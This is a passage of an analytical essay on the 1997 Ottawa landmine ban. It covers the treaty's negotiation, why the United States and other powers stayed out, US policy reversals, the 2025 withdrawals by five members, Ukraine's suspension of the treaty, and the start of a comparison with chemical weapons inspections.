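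The protocol also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" for a person to set off. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, report that the ICRC, for which both worked, strongly opposed the word "primarily". It feared that governments would claim another primary purpose for mines plainly meant for people.

More than 40 governments already wanted a complete ban, and as the review conference closed, Canada announced that it would host a meeting for them. Fifty states came to Ottawa in October 1996 as full participants, including the United States, Britain and France. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea sent observers, and China did not attend. At the closing session, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. The invitation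 surprised the other delegations. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that won the Nobel Peace Prize a year later, immediately supported it.

Austria wrote the drafts of the treaty. Meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels followed during 1997, and attendance grew from 111 governments to 156. In Brussels, 97 of them signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. Only governments that had endorsed it could vote at the final conference in Oslo, though others could attend as observers. By not endorsing the declaration, most governments likely to object had excluded themselves from any vote under the two-thirds rule.

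The United States preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, where Russia and China were members and decisions required consensus, but that effort stalled. The US ambassador there, Stephen Ledogar, said in February 1997 that some developing countries called mines "the poor man's weapons" and said rich countries now wanted to take them away (Arms Control Association, 1997). Non-aligned countries also argued that a ban was a humanitarian matter and did not belong in an arms control body.

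In December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation, 121 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa. It took effect in March 1999.

### What the treaty requires

Each member promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. It must destroy its stocks within four years of becoming bound and clear its mined land within ten. The other members can extend the clearance deadline by up to ten years at a time. Members report annually on their stocks and minefields, and those with the means must help others clear mines and care for survivors. If one member suspects another of cheating, members can send a fact-finding mission by majority vote.

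The treaty still allows anti-vehicle mines, as well as directional charges such as the Claymore if a soldier sets them off by remote control. Members may also keep a small number of live mines for training deminers. Several governments said in 1997 that they took this to mean one or two thousand, but Finland reported 15,509 in 2025 and Bangladesh 12,050, according to UNODA's *Siem Reap Angkor* (2025), a progress report for a meeting of the treaty's members.

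The ban on reservations was in Austria's first draft. At Oslo, several states tried and failed to delete it or add an exception for wartime. Because of the ban, the United States could not join the treaty with a reservation on one point, as it later did with the protocol on incendiary weapons. It had to persuade the conference to write the terms it wanted into the text.

### Oslo, September 1997

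The United States kept its distance from the drafting until 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened, when it announced that it would take part. Many supporters of the ban would rather it had stayed away than come to rewrite the text, as the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* had reported before the announcement. Its delegation asked for four main changes, in varying combinations:

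- an exception for forces supporting a United Nations command that had concluded an armistice, which in practice meant Korea;
- a definition that would allow the anti-personnel mines packaged with some American anti-tank mines;
- a delay of nine years before certain provisions applied;
- a right to withdraw if attacked.

The United States packaged anti-personnel mines with anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from walking up to the anti-tank mines and removing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, a 1998 briefing for Congress, lists three systems that scattered the two types together: Gator, which aircraft drop; Volcano, which trucks and helicopters dispense; and MOPMS, which soldiers set up on foot. The mines destroy themselves after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days.

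The draft treaty allowed an "anti-handling device" that was part of an anti-vehicle mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. The American delegation proposed adding "or near". With that change, a small mine lying beside an anti-vehicle mine would have counted as an anti-handling device and been legal. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) quotes a negotiator who compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

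The delegation conceded more on Korea. It dropped its demand for a permanent exception and asked instead for the nine-year delay, during which it could have kept its mines there, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. On 16 September it obtained a 24-hour pause to look for support. That night the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, and President Clinton discussed by telephone whether the United States could drop every demand except a long delay. The ICBL and the firmest supporters of a ban denounced even that. The next day the chief American delegate, Eric Newsom, said he had not found enough support, RFE/RL (1997) reported, and the conference agreed on the text without a vote.

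The African delegations made up about a third of the participants and came from some of the most heavily mined countries in the world. They all opposed any exception, and Velin reports that this was enough to deny the American amendments a two-thirds majority. Venezuela wanted to keep the right to lay mines when its territory was seriously threatened, and Australia wanted to exempt mines that could harm only combatants, although hardly anyone thought such mines existed. Accepting the American amendments would have made these requests harder to refuse. Delegates said privately that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban, so a weaker text would gain one country at most.

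On 17 September, Clinton (1997) explained the decision in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*. He said that the United States had needed time to find alternatives to its anti-personnel mines and permission to keep its anti-tank mines. In Korea, 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers, with Seoul only 27 miles from the border. The mines there lay in marked fields away from civilians. He did not mention a right to withdraw, which suggests that it mattered less than the other requests.

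Clinton also said that the treaty would ban American anti-tank mines, which was misleading because it would have banned only the anti-personnel mines packaged with them. His complaint that other countries' anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices stayed legal was more reasonable. An anti-handling device goes off when someone tampers with the anti-tank mine, while a scattered anti-personnel mine can kill a person walking past. But some anti-handling devices are so sensitive that a light touch sets them off, and the conference argued over those too.

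### Whether concessions would have brought the United States in

Clinton would probably have signed if the conference had accepted both of his final conditions. He publicly thanked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, for changing their position three times during the talks, so they would presumably have accepted a treaty that met those conditions. A delay alone might not have been enough. Maslen and Herby write that the conference considered a transition period open to any state, but dropped the idea because the United States did not think it would be enough to allow it to join early.

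Ratification was less certain. Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines* judged that the Senate would never have approved the treaty against the advice of the top commanders, though the vote might have gone differently with their support. There was some support in Congress for limits on mines. In 1996 it had passed a one-year ban on American use, due to start in 1999, which the administration then asked it to repeal.

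Of the two conditions, adding the words "or near" would have weakened the ban much more than a nine-year delay for Korea. The wording would have created a permanent exception open to every member, and any army could have scattered anti-personnel mines legally by adding a few anti-tank mines. The delay applied to fenced minefields on one border and had an end date. It also had a precedent in the amended protocol, which had given states nine years to meet its technical standards.

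The delay might only have postponed the problem, though. Clinton ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives by 2003 for most of the world and by 2006 for Korea. Both dates passed, and the 2022 American policy statement that UNODA reproduces still made an exception for Korea. If the United States had joined with a delay, it might have had to choose around 2006 between giving up its mines in Korea and leaving the treaty. Membership might instead have pushed the Pentagon to find substitutes faster.

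American membership would have had limited practical benefit at first. By Clinton's account, the United States had already destroyed 1.5 million long-lived mines and planned to destroy another 1.5 million by 1999, keeping only those for Korea. Given their aims, the ban's supporters were right to refuse the new definition. Their refusal to allow a short delay for Korea is harder to defend, but Clinton insisted on both, so accepting the delay alone would probably not have changed the outcome.

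### The reasons other states gave

UNODA's report collects non-members' most recent statements on the treaty. For the states that matter most here, apart from the United States, they come to this:

| State and year | Reason for staying out | Limits it says it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2017 | Technical, organisational and financial problems; may join in future | Has stopped making the most dangerous blast mines |
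| China, 2018 | None given; accepts the treaty's principles | Has stopped importing mines that fall short of the amended protocol |
| India, 2022 | Long and difficult borders; needs effective, affordable alternatives | No exports |
| Pakistan, 2023 | Security needs; wants affordable, non-lethal alternatives | No exports; has made only detectable mines since 1997 |
| Israel, 2023 | Minefields keep armed infiltrators out | No exports since 1994 |
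| South Korea, 2025 | "Unique security situation" on the peninsula | No exports; no new mines for several years |
| North Korea | No statement | None reported |

Most of these statements were made two decades or more after the decision to stay out, so they may be later justifications rather than the original reasons. The reasons Russia gives have changed. In its closing statement at Oslo, which it attended as an observer, Russia complained that the treaty ignored the "legitimate interests" of states that had not taken full part, and said that it contradicted the amended protocol. By 2017 it was citing practical difficulties. These may be real, since destroying a large stockpile is expensive, but they do not show whether the Russian army wanted to keep its mines.

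China's entry is the least informative because it gives no reason for China's staying out. It praises the treaty's humanitarian aims and lists Chinese help with demining. China is the only state in the table that UNODA records as voting for the General Assembly's 2024 resolution supporting the treaty, a vote that did not oblige it to give up any mines.

India and Pakistan give nearly the same reasons. Both praise the amended protocol for taking account of what armies legitimately need, and say that better alternatives to mines would make a complete ban easier. Pakistan also supports a treaty against transferring anti-personnel mines, which would keep them away from armed groups but let its own army keep its mines. Similarly, a state that adopts an export ban like those in the table gives up some income but can still defend its border with mines.

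Neither India nor Pakistan says that it is waiting for the other, but Armenia and Azerbaijan are more direct. Armenia said in 1997 that it would join only if its neighbours made a similar commitment, and Azerbaijan said in 2023 that Armenia's military posture prevented it from joining. Neighbours can sometimes solve this problem together. At Oslo, nobody expected Turkey to sign unless Greece did, and in September 2003 both countries deposited the papers to join on the same day.

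Some states outside the treaty also object to how it was made. Egypt argues that governments should conclude such agreements within the United Nations. It also complains that the treaty makes Egypt responsible for millions of mines that foreign armies left in its deserts during the Second World War.

### Why Britain and France joined

Britain had not always supported a total ban. During the CCW review, it and the United States argued that some anti-personnel mines were acceptable, and their arguments helped to produce the protocol's technical standards. At Oslo the two countries again opposed wording that implied such mines were indiscriminate by nature. Britain signed the treaty even though they lost that argument.

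One change was that the Labour Party had won the British election of May 1997 after promising in its manifesto to ban the mines. The new foreign secretary, Robin Cook, welcomed the Oslo text with obvious pride and gave part of the credit to Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines and died the day before the conference opened. Her death brought the talks enormous publicity, but Labour had already promised a ban. Her death also moved Clinton, according to Time, but the United States did not sign.

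Before the Ottawa process began, France had proposed the CCW review and wanted tighter rules. It also wanted the new treaty to leave room for work in the Conference on Disarmament, where it planned to join the United States in promoting a ban on landmine transfers. France could therefore support the Ottawa treaty and still work in the forum that the other major powers preferred.

Both countries could give up mines without losing much militarily. Neither had a hostile army across a land border, and neither had the main responsibility for defending South Korea. Britain did have a problem in the Falkland Islands, where Argentine troops had left plastic mines that were very hard to find. It proposed an exception for nearly worthless land. The final treaty instead let members ask for more time to clear mines, which removed a possible reason for Britain to refuse. Low military need is therefore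 a good explanation for why Britain could change its position, and the change of government for when it did.

### The military case for mines

Armies use anti-personnel mines mainly to delay an attack. The mines slow attackers, steer them towards places where guns can hit them, and stop soldiers on foot from removing anti-tank mines. The White House's *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997) made this argument for the border north of Seoul, where mines were supposed to delay an invasion until aircraft and reinforcements arrived. The Congressional Research Service adds that mines became more important to the US Army as it shrank. In the army's simulations and exercises, advanced mines halved friendly casualties and doubled the enemy's.

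The ICRC's 1996 study is the best-known reply. Its main author, Patrick Blagden, was a former British brigadier who had advised the UN on demining. He reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq laid an estimated nine million mines in Kuwait, but an American division that had expected to take 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions took two.

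Blagden also described the harm that mines did to the armies using them. During the Korean War, UN troops considered minefields vital to their positions, but Chinese infantry often walked through them and accepted the losses. UN soldiers strayed into their own minefields, and Chinese troops dug up mines to use themselves. In a 1997 exercise in California, the American army's own mines caused 45 simulated casualties, 23 of them when a unit drove across a minefield that friendly aircraft had just laid.

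The evidence on India and Pakistan supports both sides of the argument. An Indian general, Dipankar Banerjee, told the ICRC's experts that both armies mapped their minefields carefully during their wars and cleared them quickly afterwards. Civilian casualties were reportedly negligible, which supports the two governments' claim that they use mines responsibly. But the study judged that the mines made little difference to the outcome of the wars, and Banerjee estimated that well-trained attackers lost only 1 to 3 percent of their men crossing them.

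Most weapons would fail the test of deciding a war, however. A commander near Seoul would care whether a minefield delayed an attack by a few hours, and the study provides little evidence on that. A 1994 report for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which the ICRC quotes, concluded that anti-personnel mines would be highly valuable only under demanding conditions, in which a defender faced attackers who got close and then fought on foot. Few of the wars that the United States expected to fight fit that description, but an invasion of South Korea might have.

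The answers also seem to have depended on which experts were asked. In January 1994, military experts from national armed forces told the ICRC unanimously that there was no good alternative to mines. Two years later, a different group unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. By August 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed the second group's conclusion. They included a former head of the French armed forces and the general who had commanded British troops in the Gulf War, but nobody from the United States, Russia, China, Pakistan, Israel or either Korea.

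The study shows that mines were not essential in most wars, but it does not show that they were useless in Korea. Governments that called mines essential had mostly relied on doctrine and simulations, and the ICRC complained, with some justification, that these governments rarely produced historical evidence.

### Which explanation fits best

The refusals fit best with armed forces' belief that mines were useful. At Oslo, the United States specified which mines it wanted to keep and on which border. India, Israel and Pakistan also say they need mines for defence, and South Korea cites its security situation.

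The talks offer little evidence that verification kept the largest armies out. One senior source told Velin that the loose verification rules had put off Russia, China and India. But neither the United States nor any country in the table complained about verification in its statement, and at Oslo the United States had asked for stronger transparency measures.

Russia and Egypt had a real grievance about the rules of the Oslo conference, but those rules probably did not decide whether the major powers joined the treaty. The powers that disliked Oslo could have negotiated a ban on their own terms in the Conference on Disarmament, where they had a veto. The proposal with the most support there in 1997 began with a ban on transfers, and observers doubted that it would get any further. These powers did accept the amended protocol, which fits the preference for undemanding treaties that Downs and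 colleagues describe. A total ban required so much more of India than of France because landmines were more useful to India's military.

A government's view of how useful its mines are depends on more than geography. Singapore, an island with no land border to mine, has stayed out because it considers a blanket ban incompatible with legitimate self-defence. Jordan ratified the treaty in 1998, even though it has long borders with Israel and Syria, neither of which has joined. A former chairman of Jordan's joint chiefs of staff had already endorsed the ICRC's conclusion that the harm mines do to people outweighs their usefulness.

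## What the landmine ban changed outside its membership, and why five members left

Governments that refused the Ottawa treaty because they valued their mines kept the legal right to lay them. The ban's supporters argue that it restrained these governments anyway by making mines shameful. The political scientist Richard Price explained how this could work in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), a study of the campaign. Campaigners linked mines to weapons that most people already found unacceptable, such as poison gas. They also made governments say publicly why they needed mines, which armies had previously been able to lay without explanation.

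If Price is right, states outside the treaty should lay fewer mines than before, and should deny or excuse the ones they do lay. But armies may simply have had less use for mines after the Cold War, in which case they gave up little by holding back. Both explanations predict restraint when there is no major war, but they differ on what happens when a war makes mines attractive again, as the war in Ukraine has since 2022.

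### Use, production, trade and casualties

By November 2026 the treaty had 162 parties, after five of the earlier 166 left and Lebanon joined, and 35 states were outside it. Most of the evidence on how those 35 behave comes from the yearly *Landmine Monitor*. Its publisher, the ICBL, is both the ban's leading advocate and its main record-keeper, though its researchers are fairly open about what they cannot confirm.

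Production has changed most. More than 50 states have made anti-personnel mines at some time, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), and as many as 40 have stopped. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States were outside the treaty when they stopped. *Landmine Monitor 2025* still lists twelve non-members as producers, but it includes any that have not promised to give up production for good. Singapore is listed even though its only known manufacturer said in 2015 that it had left the business. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines. In 2021, India's army began receiving an order of 700,000 mines of a new model, the Nipun.

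The record on use is worse. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the Monitor began in 1999. Russia used them in Chechnya, and India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border during their 2001–02 crisis. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) claims that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided the weapon. That is much truer of China and the United States than of Russia or India.

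Governments outside the treaty have mostly stopped exporting mines, but some of them stopped before the treaty existed. The United States adopted an export moratorium in October 1992, the same month six organisations founded the ICBL, and Israel adopted one in 1994. The treaty therefore cannot have contributed to these decisions, though early humanitarian pressure may have.

Votes in the UN General Assembly are weak evidence of a state's commitment to the treaty, because voting for a resolution doesn't oblige a government to do anything. Support for the yearly resolution in favour of the treaty rose from 142 states in 1997 to 173 in 2024, more than the number of treaty members. Russia, which had abstained for years, cast the only vote against in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all supported the resolution regularly until they decided to leave the treaty. In October 2024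 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in urging every state to join the treaty without delay. Six months later its prime minister announced that Finland was preparing to withdraw.

Casualties fell for years and then rose. The US State Department's estimate from the mid-1990s works out to about 24,000 deaths and injuries a year. By 2013 the Monitor was recording fewer than 3,500. The size of the fall is uncertain because the first figure is an estimate and the second counts only recorded cases. For 2025 the Monitor recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which contributes to the Monitor's report. At least 84 percent were civilians.

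That total includes people hurt by other explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, and by mines that armies laid decades ago. In 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties, about a quarter. Improvised mines, mainly the work of armed groups, caused 2,077. The total is therefore a poor measure of whether governments are respecting the ban. Casualties from factory-made mines are a better measure, and they tripled between 2020 and 2024.

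### Stigma or falling demand

There is good evidence that some armies had lost interest in mines before anyone banned them. American forces laid 117,634 anti-personnel mines in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from the Quaker lobbying group FCNL. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2002 that the armed services had no evidence that these mines caused any Iraqi losses. Some American commanders had been reluctant to use them because the mines might kill their own troops or slow their advance.

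The United States then spent two decades mostly attacking weaker armies or hunting insurgents, and used anti-personnel mines in a single incident, in Afghanistan in 2002 (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). This fits Price's account, but mines would have been little help in those wars anyway. China's restraint is even harder to interpret, because China has fought no war since the treaty was written.

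Russia had a strong military reason to lay mines once its 2022 invasion of Ukraine turned into a war over fixed front lines, and the Monitor calls its mine use there the most widespread in decades. Its forces have used at least 13 types, some made as recently as 2021, and its drones have dropped small plastic mines in residential areas of Kherson. Whatever stigma the treaty had created did not stop this, so falling demand better explains why Russia used fewer mines in quieter years.

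The stigma against landmines influenced some armed groups that could never have joined the treaty. Since 1997, at least 70 armed groups have promised not to use anti-personnel mines, although many have since split up or disappeared. No group made a new promise between January 2024 and October 2025.

### American policy as a test

The United States is a better test of the stigma against landmines than Russia. It stayed outside the treaty but kept debating how closely to follow it, and its five policies in 21 years show how much each administration was willing to give up.

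| Policy | Where US forces may use anti-personnel mines | New production |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, 2004 | Anywhere if self-destructing; long-lived mines only in Korea, until the end of 2010 | Allowed if self-destructing |
| Obama, 2014 | Korean Peninsula only | Ended |
| Trump, 2020 | Anywhere if self-destructing | Allowed if self-destructing |
| Biden, 2022 | Korean Peninsula only | Ended |
| Trump, December 2025 (interim) | Anywhere if self-destructing | Allowed if self-destructing |

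George W. Bush's administration ruled out joining the treaty but promised to give up long-lived mines, including anti-vehicle mines. It held that mines harmed civilians by staying active after a war, so it accepted mines that self-destruct. Barack Obama's policy came much closer to the treaty's rule. Outside Korea, it also barred the United States from helping or encouraging other countries to do what the treaty forbids, according to Army Technology, a trade publication.

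Donald Trump cancelled Obama's limits in January 2020. The White House said the Pentagon thought they could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage" in a conflict. In June 2022 Joe Biden restored most of the limits. He also promised not to export or transfer the mines, with some exceptions, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation.

That promise lasted less than two and a half years. On 20 November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which it called a "limited exception", and on 2 December it announced a second batch. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, explained that Russian soldiers were now advancing on foot ahead of their armoured vehicles. The Pentagon's consultants had found in 1994 that mines would be highly valuable in similar conditions. Ukraine was a member of the treaty, which barred it from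 accepting the mines.

The next reversal came a year later, on 2 December 2025, when Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, signed a memorandum ordering a review within 90 days and setting an interim policy until he approved a permanent one (Department of War, 2025). The interim policy has no geographic limits. Regional commanders may authorise mines when they judge them necessary "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and they tell the secretary afterwards. The armed forces may destroy only mines that are unsafe or no longer work. Hegseth calls mines a "force multiplier" against enemies who may have larger numbers, an argument close to the one the Clinton administration made about Korea.

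American policy has thus changed with the party in the White House three times since 2014. A strong stigma against mines would have kept the policy in place after at least one of those elections. But the interim policy still bans long-lived mines. Every mine that American forces activate, including those laid by hand, must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that disables it. The CCW's amended protocol does not require this of hand-laid mines in marked and guarded fields. No president since Bush has tried to bring long-lived mines back, even when free to do so. That is probably the best evidence that the campaign changed American conduct, although an army that expects to keep moving also has its own reasons to avoid mines that stay active.

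### The mines near Shiraz

In late March 2026, about a month after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian media published pictures of what they called explosive packages dropped by American aircraft near the city of Shiraz. The investigative group Bellingcat and outside weapons experts identified the objects as BLU-91/B anti-vehicle mines. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2026), an online catalogue of weapons photographed in conflicts, adds that a square fitting on one mine showed it came from an air-dropped cluster bomb. The United States was the only country in the war known to own the Gator system, which scatters these mines.

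*Landmine Monitor 2026* reports that open-source researchers reviewed and located images indicating that American forces "may have used antivehicle mines" from the Gator system in or near populated areas of Iran, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The Ottawa treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, so even a member could have used them, subject to the ordinary laws of war.

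The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, says that the Monitor lists the United States as "possibly" among the non-members that recently used mines, but doesn't explain that the evidence concerns anti-vehicle mines. Human Rights Watch's summary names Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as non-members that used anti-personnel mines, but not the United States.

The doubt remains because Gator bombs can carry both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, the mixture that the American delegation tried to protect at Oslo. An analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes saw no anti-personnel mines in the photographs but warned that some might not have been found yet, according to Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked the Pentagon for answers. So far, the incident shows that the United States was probably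 willing to scatter mines from the air for the first time since 1991, but not that it broke its long abstention from anti-personnel mines.

### Why five members left

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty, which no member had left before. They said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in the weapons they might use. Finland followed on 1 April.

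Three of the five countries' armed forces had recently said that they did not need the mines, which makes military need a less obvious explanation for leaving. In January 2024 the Latvian army advised against withdrawal. Its commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that more modern weapons could do the job better, that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry, and that watching minefields day and night would take too many soldiers. In December 2024 his Estonian counterpart, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. The Finnish Defence Forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability.

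Positions had changed by the spring of 2025, possibly because the generals had learned from the fighting in Ukraine, where infantry attacks on foot had become common and weakened Kalniņš's point about mechanised troops. Alternatively, politicians may have wanted to show Russia, and their own voters, that they would rule nothing out. Finland completed a review in March 2025 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the case for leaving was military. The ministers' emphasis on freedom of choice suggests that they valued the option of using mines more than any particular plan for them.

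The treaty's exit rule may have led the five members to leave sooner, because it requires six months' notice and keeps a state bound while it is at war. The rule is meant to stop members from leaving when mines are most tempting, but it also means that a government afraid of invasion has to leave while it is still at peace. Finland's prime minister said that his country faced no immediate military threat and that withdrawal would let it prepare. The rule is not the whole explanation, though, because a state that waited for a war would also have had no mines to lay.

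Poland plans to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, with production due to start as early as the end of 2026. The treaty's members have together destroyed about four times that many. Polish officials have also mentioned exporting mines to allies. Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028, roughly the number it destroyed after joining in 2012. Latvia and Lithuania have said they intend to develop or acquire mines too. In 2025 Estonia also talked of acquiring new stocks, but Human Rights Watch's 2026 summary does not list it among the states with such plans.

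In 2025, at least 22 other members, including the United Kingdom, expressed deep concern about the withdrawals, but the Monitor called the public reaction "relatively muted". At their meeting that December, the members expressed "regret" and described the withdrawals as a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

Lithuania had already left the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, a related treaty with the same six-month rule and wartime exception. Its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, twelve days before the joint statement on mines, and it was the first country to leave that convention. It had given similar reasons, citing the threat from Russia and the Lithuanian army's need for every available means of defence.

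The cluster munitions ban seems to have restrained outsiders even less than the mine ban. Russia and Ukraine, neither a member, have both used cluster munitions in their war. The United States sent them to Ukraine in July 2023, sixteen months before it sent anti-personnel mines. The delay may reflect a stronger stigma against mines, or just Biden's written promise not to transfer them. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, according to MAG (2026), a mine-clearance charity.

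### Ukraine's "suspension"

Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war, so on 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation until the war with Russia ended. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines gave the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage".

Ukraine's legal case, set out in a note to its bill, rests on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under narrow conditions, the article lets a state withdraw from a treaty or suspend it after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis for their consent. Ukraine says it joined the Ottawa treaty relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised not to use force against it. Ukraine argues that Russia's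 invasion destroyed that basis.

The ICBL and Human Rights Watch reply that a war cannot be an unforeseen change for a treaty about weapons of war. Members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", and the treaty forbids reservations. The exit rule supports this reply especially well because it keeps members bound during a war. The governments that wrote it plainly expected wars, and a right to suspend the treaty in wartime would make the rule pointless.

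The Monitor also argues, less convincingly, that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Article 62 during armed conflict. Article 73 provides that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, which leaves the matter to other rules of law. Ukraine still needs a rule that permits suspension, and the Ottawa treaty contains none. The members rejected the suspension at their December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, but they imposed no penalty and called on Ukraine to keep engaging with them.

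Ukraine had broken the treaty well before July 2025. It missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile and still reported nearly 3.4 million mines. Human Rights Watch documented mine-carrying rockets that landed in and around the city of Izium in 2022, while Russia held it, and caused at least 11 civilian casualties. The Ukrainian government promised to investigate. More recently, soldiers and volunteers have posted videos of 3D-printed mines that they drop from drones, and some groups have raised money online to make 10,000 of them.

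Price's theory would predict concealment, and the Ukrainian government did conceal. Its April 2025 report to the treaty's members stated in capital letters that Ukraine did not produce anti-personnel mines. But that same month, the French newspaper Le Monde quoted the deputy director of Ukraine's Humanitarian Demining Center as saying that moral considerations "have no place when defending oneself". The soldiers who posted the videos evidently did not expect them to embarrass anyone.

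### Does a powerful neighbour outside the ban undermine it?

All five states that left border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they left because their fear of invasion had grown. Russia's refusal to join the treaty does not explain their departure on its own, since Russia was already outside it when each of them joined.

That fear would not necessarily go away if Russia joined the treaty. A defender wants mines mainly to slow attacking troops, whether or not those troops have mines of their own. Belarus belongs to the Ottawa treaty, yet ministers from Poland, Latvia and Lithuania still named it alongside Russia as a source of danger. Ukraine's complaint is different. Its army faces enormous Russian minefields, and its government objects to being the only side bound by the rules.

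Membership on both sides of a border does not guarantee restraint either. In July 2025, after several Thai soldiers lost limbs, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their disputed border. Cambodia says the mines were old. Because both countries are members, Thailand could use the treaty's procedure for demanding an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, and Cambodia replied that October. Finland could never have used it against Russia, which is not a member. But the procedure did not prevent four days of fighting between Thailand and Cambodia, which began after a mine injured five Thai soldiers.

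Some exposed states have stayed in the treaty or joined it. Norway also borders Russia, though only in the far north, and was among the states that objected to the withdrawals. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026), a French news report, notes that Lebanon joined in 2026. Its neighbours, Israel and Syria, do not belong to the treaty. The ICBL's director, Tamar Gabelnick, praised Lebanon for joining "in the midst of conflict" and said it had recognised that protecting civilians means upholding international law.

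Lebanon probably had less to give up than Finland or Poland. Other armies and militias laid most of the mines on its land, and treaty members can ask one another for help with clearance. Its decision is still a real commitment because, under the wartime exception, Lebanon cannot lawfully leave the treaty during a war once it is bound, even if its army would then find mines useful.

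## Chemical, biological and blinding laser weapons: bans that the major powers joined

If armies kept their mines because they found them useful, the bans that the major powers accepted should cover weapons they could do without. All six major powers belong to three bans that allow a comparison: the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The chemical convention has a permanent inspectorate, while the other two have no inspectors.

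### How chemical inspections work

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they own. Compliance is difficult to check because industry needs many of the same chemicals. Phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, is also used to make plastics. The convention therefore sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, and Schedule 3 covers those made in bulk by industry, such as phosgene.

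Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) declare their weapons, their weapons factories and their relevant civilian plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors to check the declarations. It also investigates alleged attacks and uses a network of independent laboratories to analyse samples, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for student debates. At an Indian plant, a routine inspection begins with a briefing of up to three hours on the site and its safety and confidentiality rules, as India's National Authority for the CWC explains. Inspectors can then tour the site, ask questions and read records.

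Routine inspections cover only sites that a state has declared. Any member can request a "challenge" inspection of undeclared sites on another member's territory, a right that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls a key element of the system. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

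The accused state can still limit what inspectors see, through a procedure called managed access. It may put papers away, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a sample of rooms instead of entering all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is unrelated to chemical weapons. Like the X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory, managed access eases the trade-off between transparency and security.

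Nobody knows how well this would work against a member determined to cheat. By 2021, 24 years after the convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that an inspection that found nothing would seem to clear the accused.

### Why Washington and Moscow accepted inspectors

Admiral William Crowe, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the late 1980s, supported American ratification. He wrote in *A Pact Critical to the Nation's Security* that soldiers first ask what an arms agreement would make them give up, and that in this case "we give up nothing". American law supports his claim, because Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to destroy its chemical stockpile by the end of 2004. The convention's deadline was April 2007, so joining gave the Pentagon more time.

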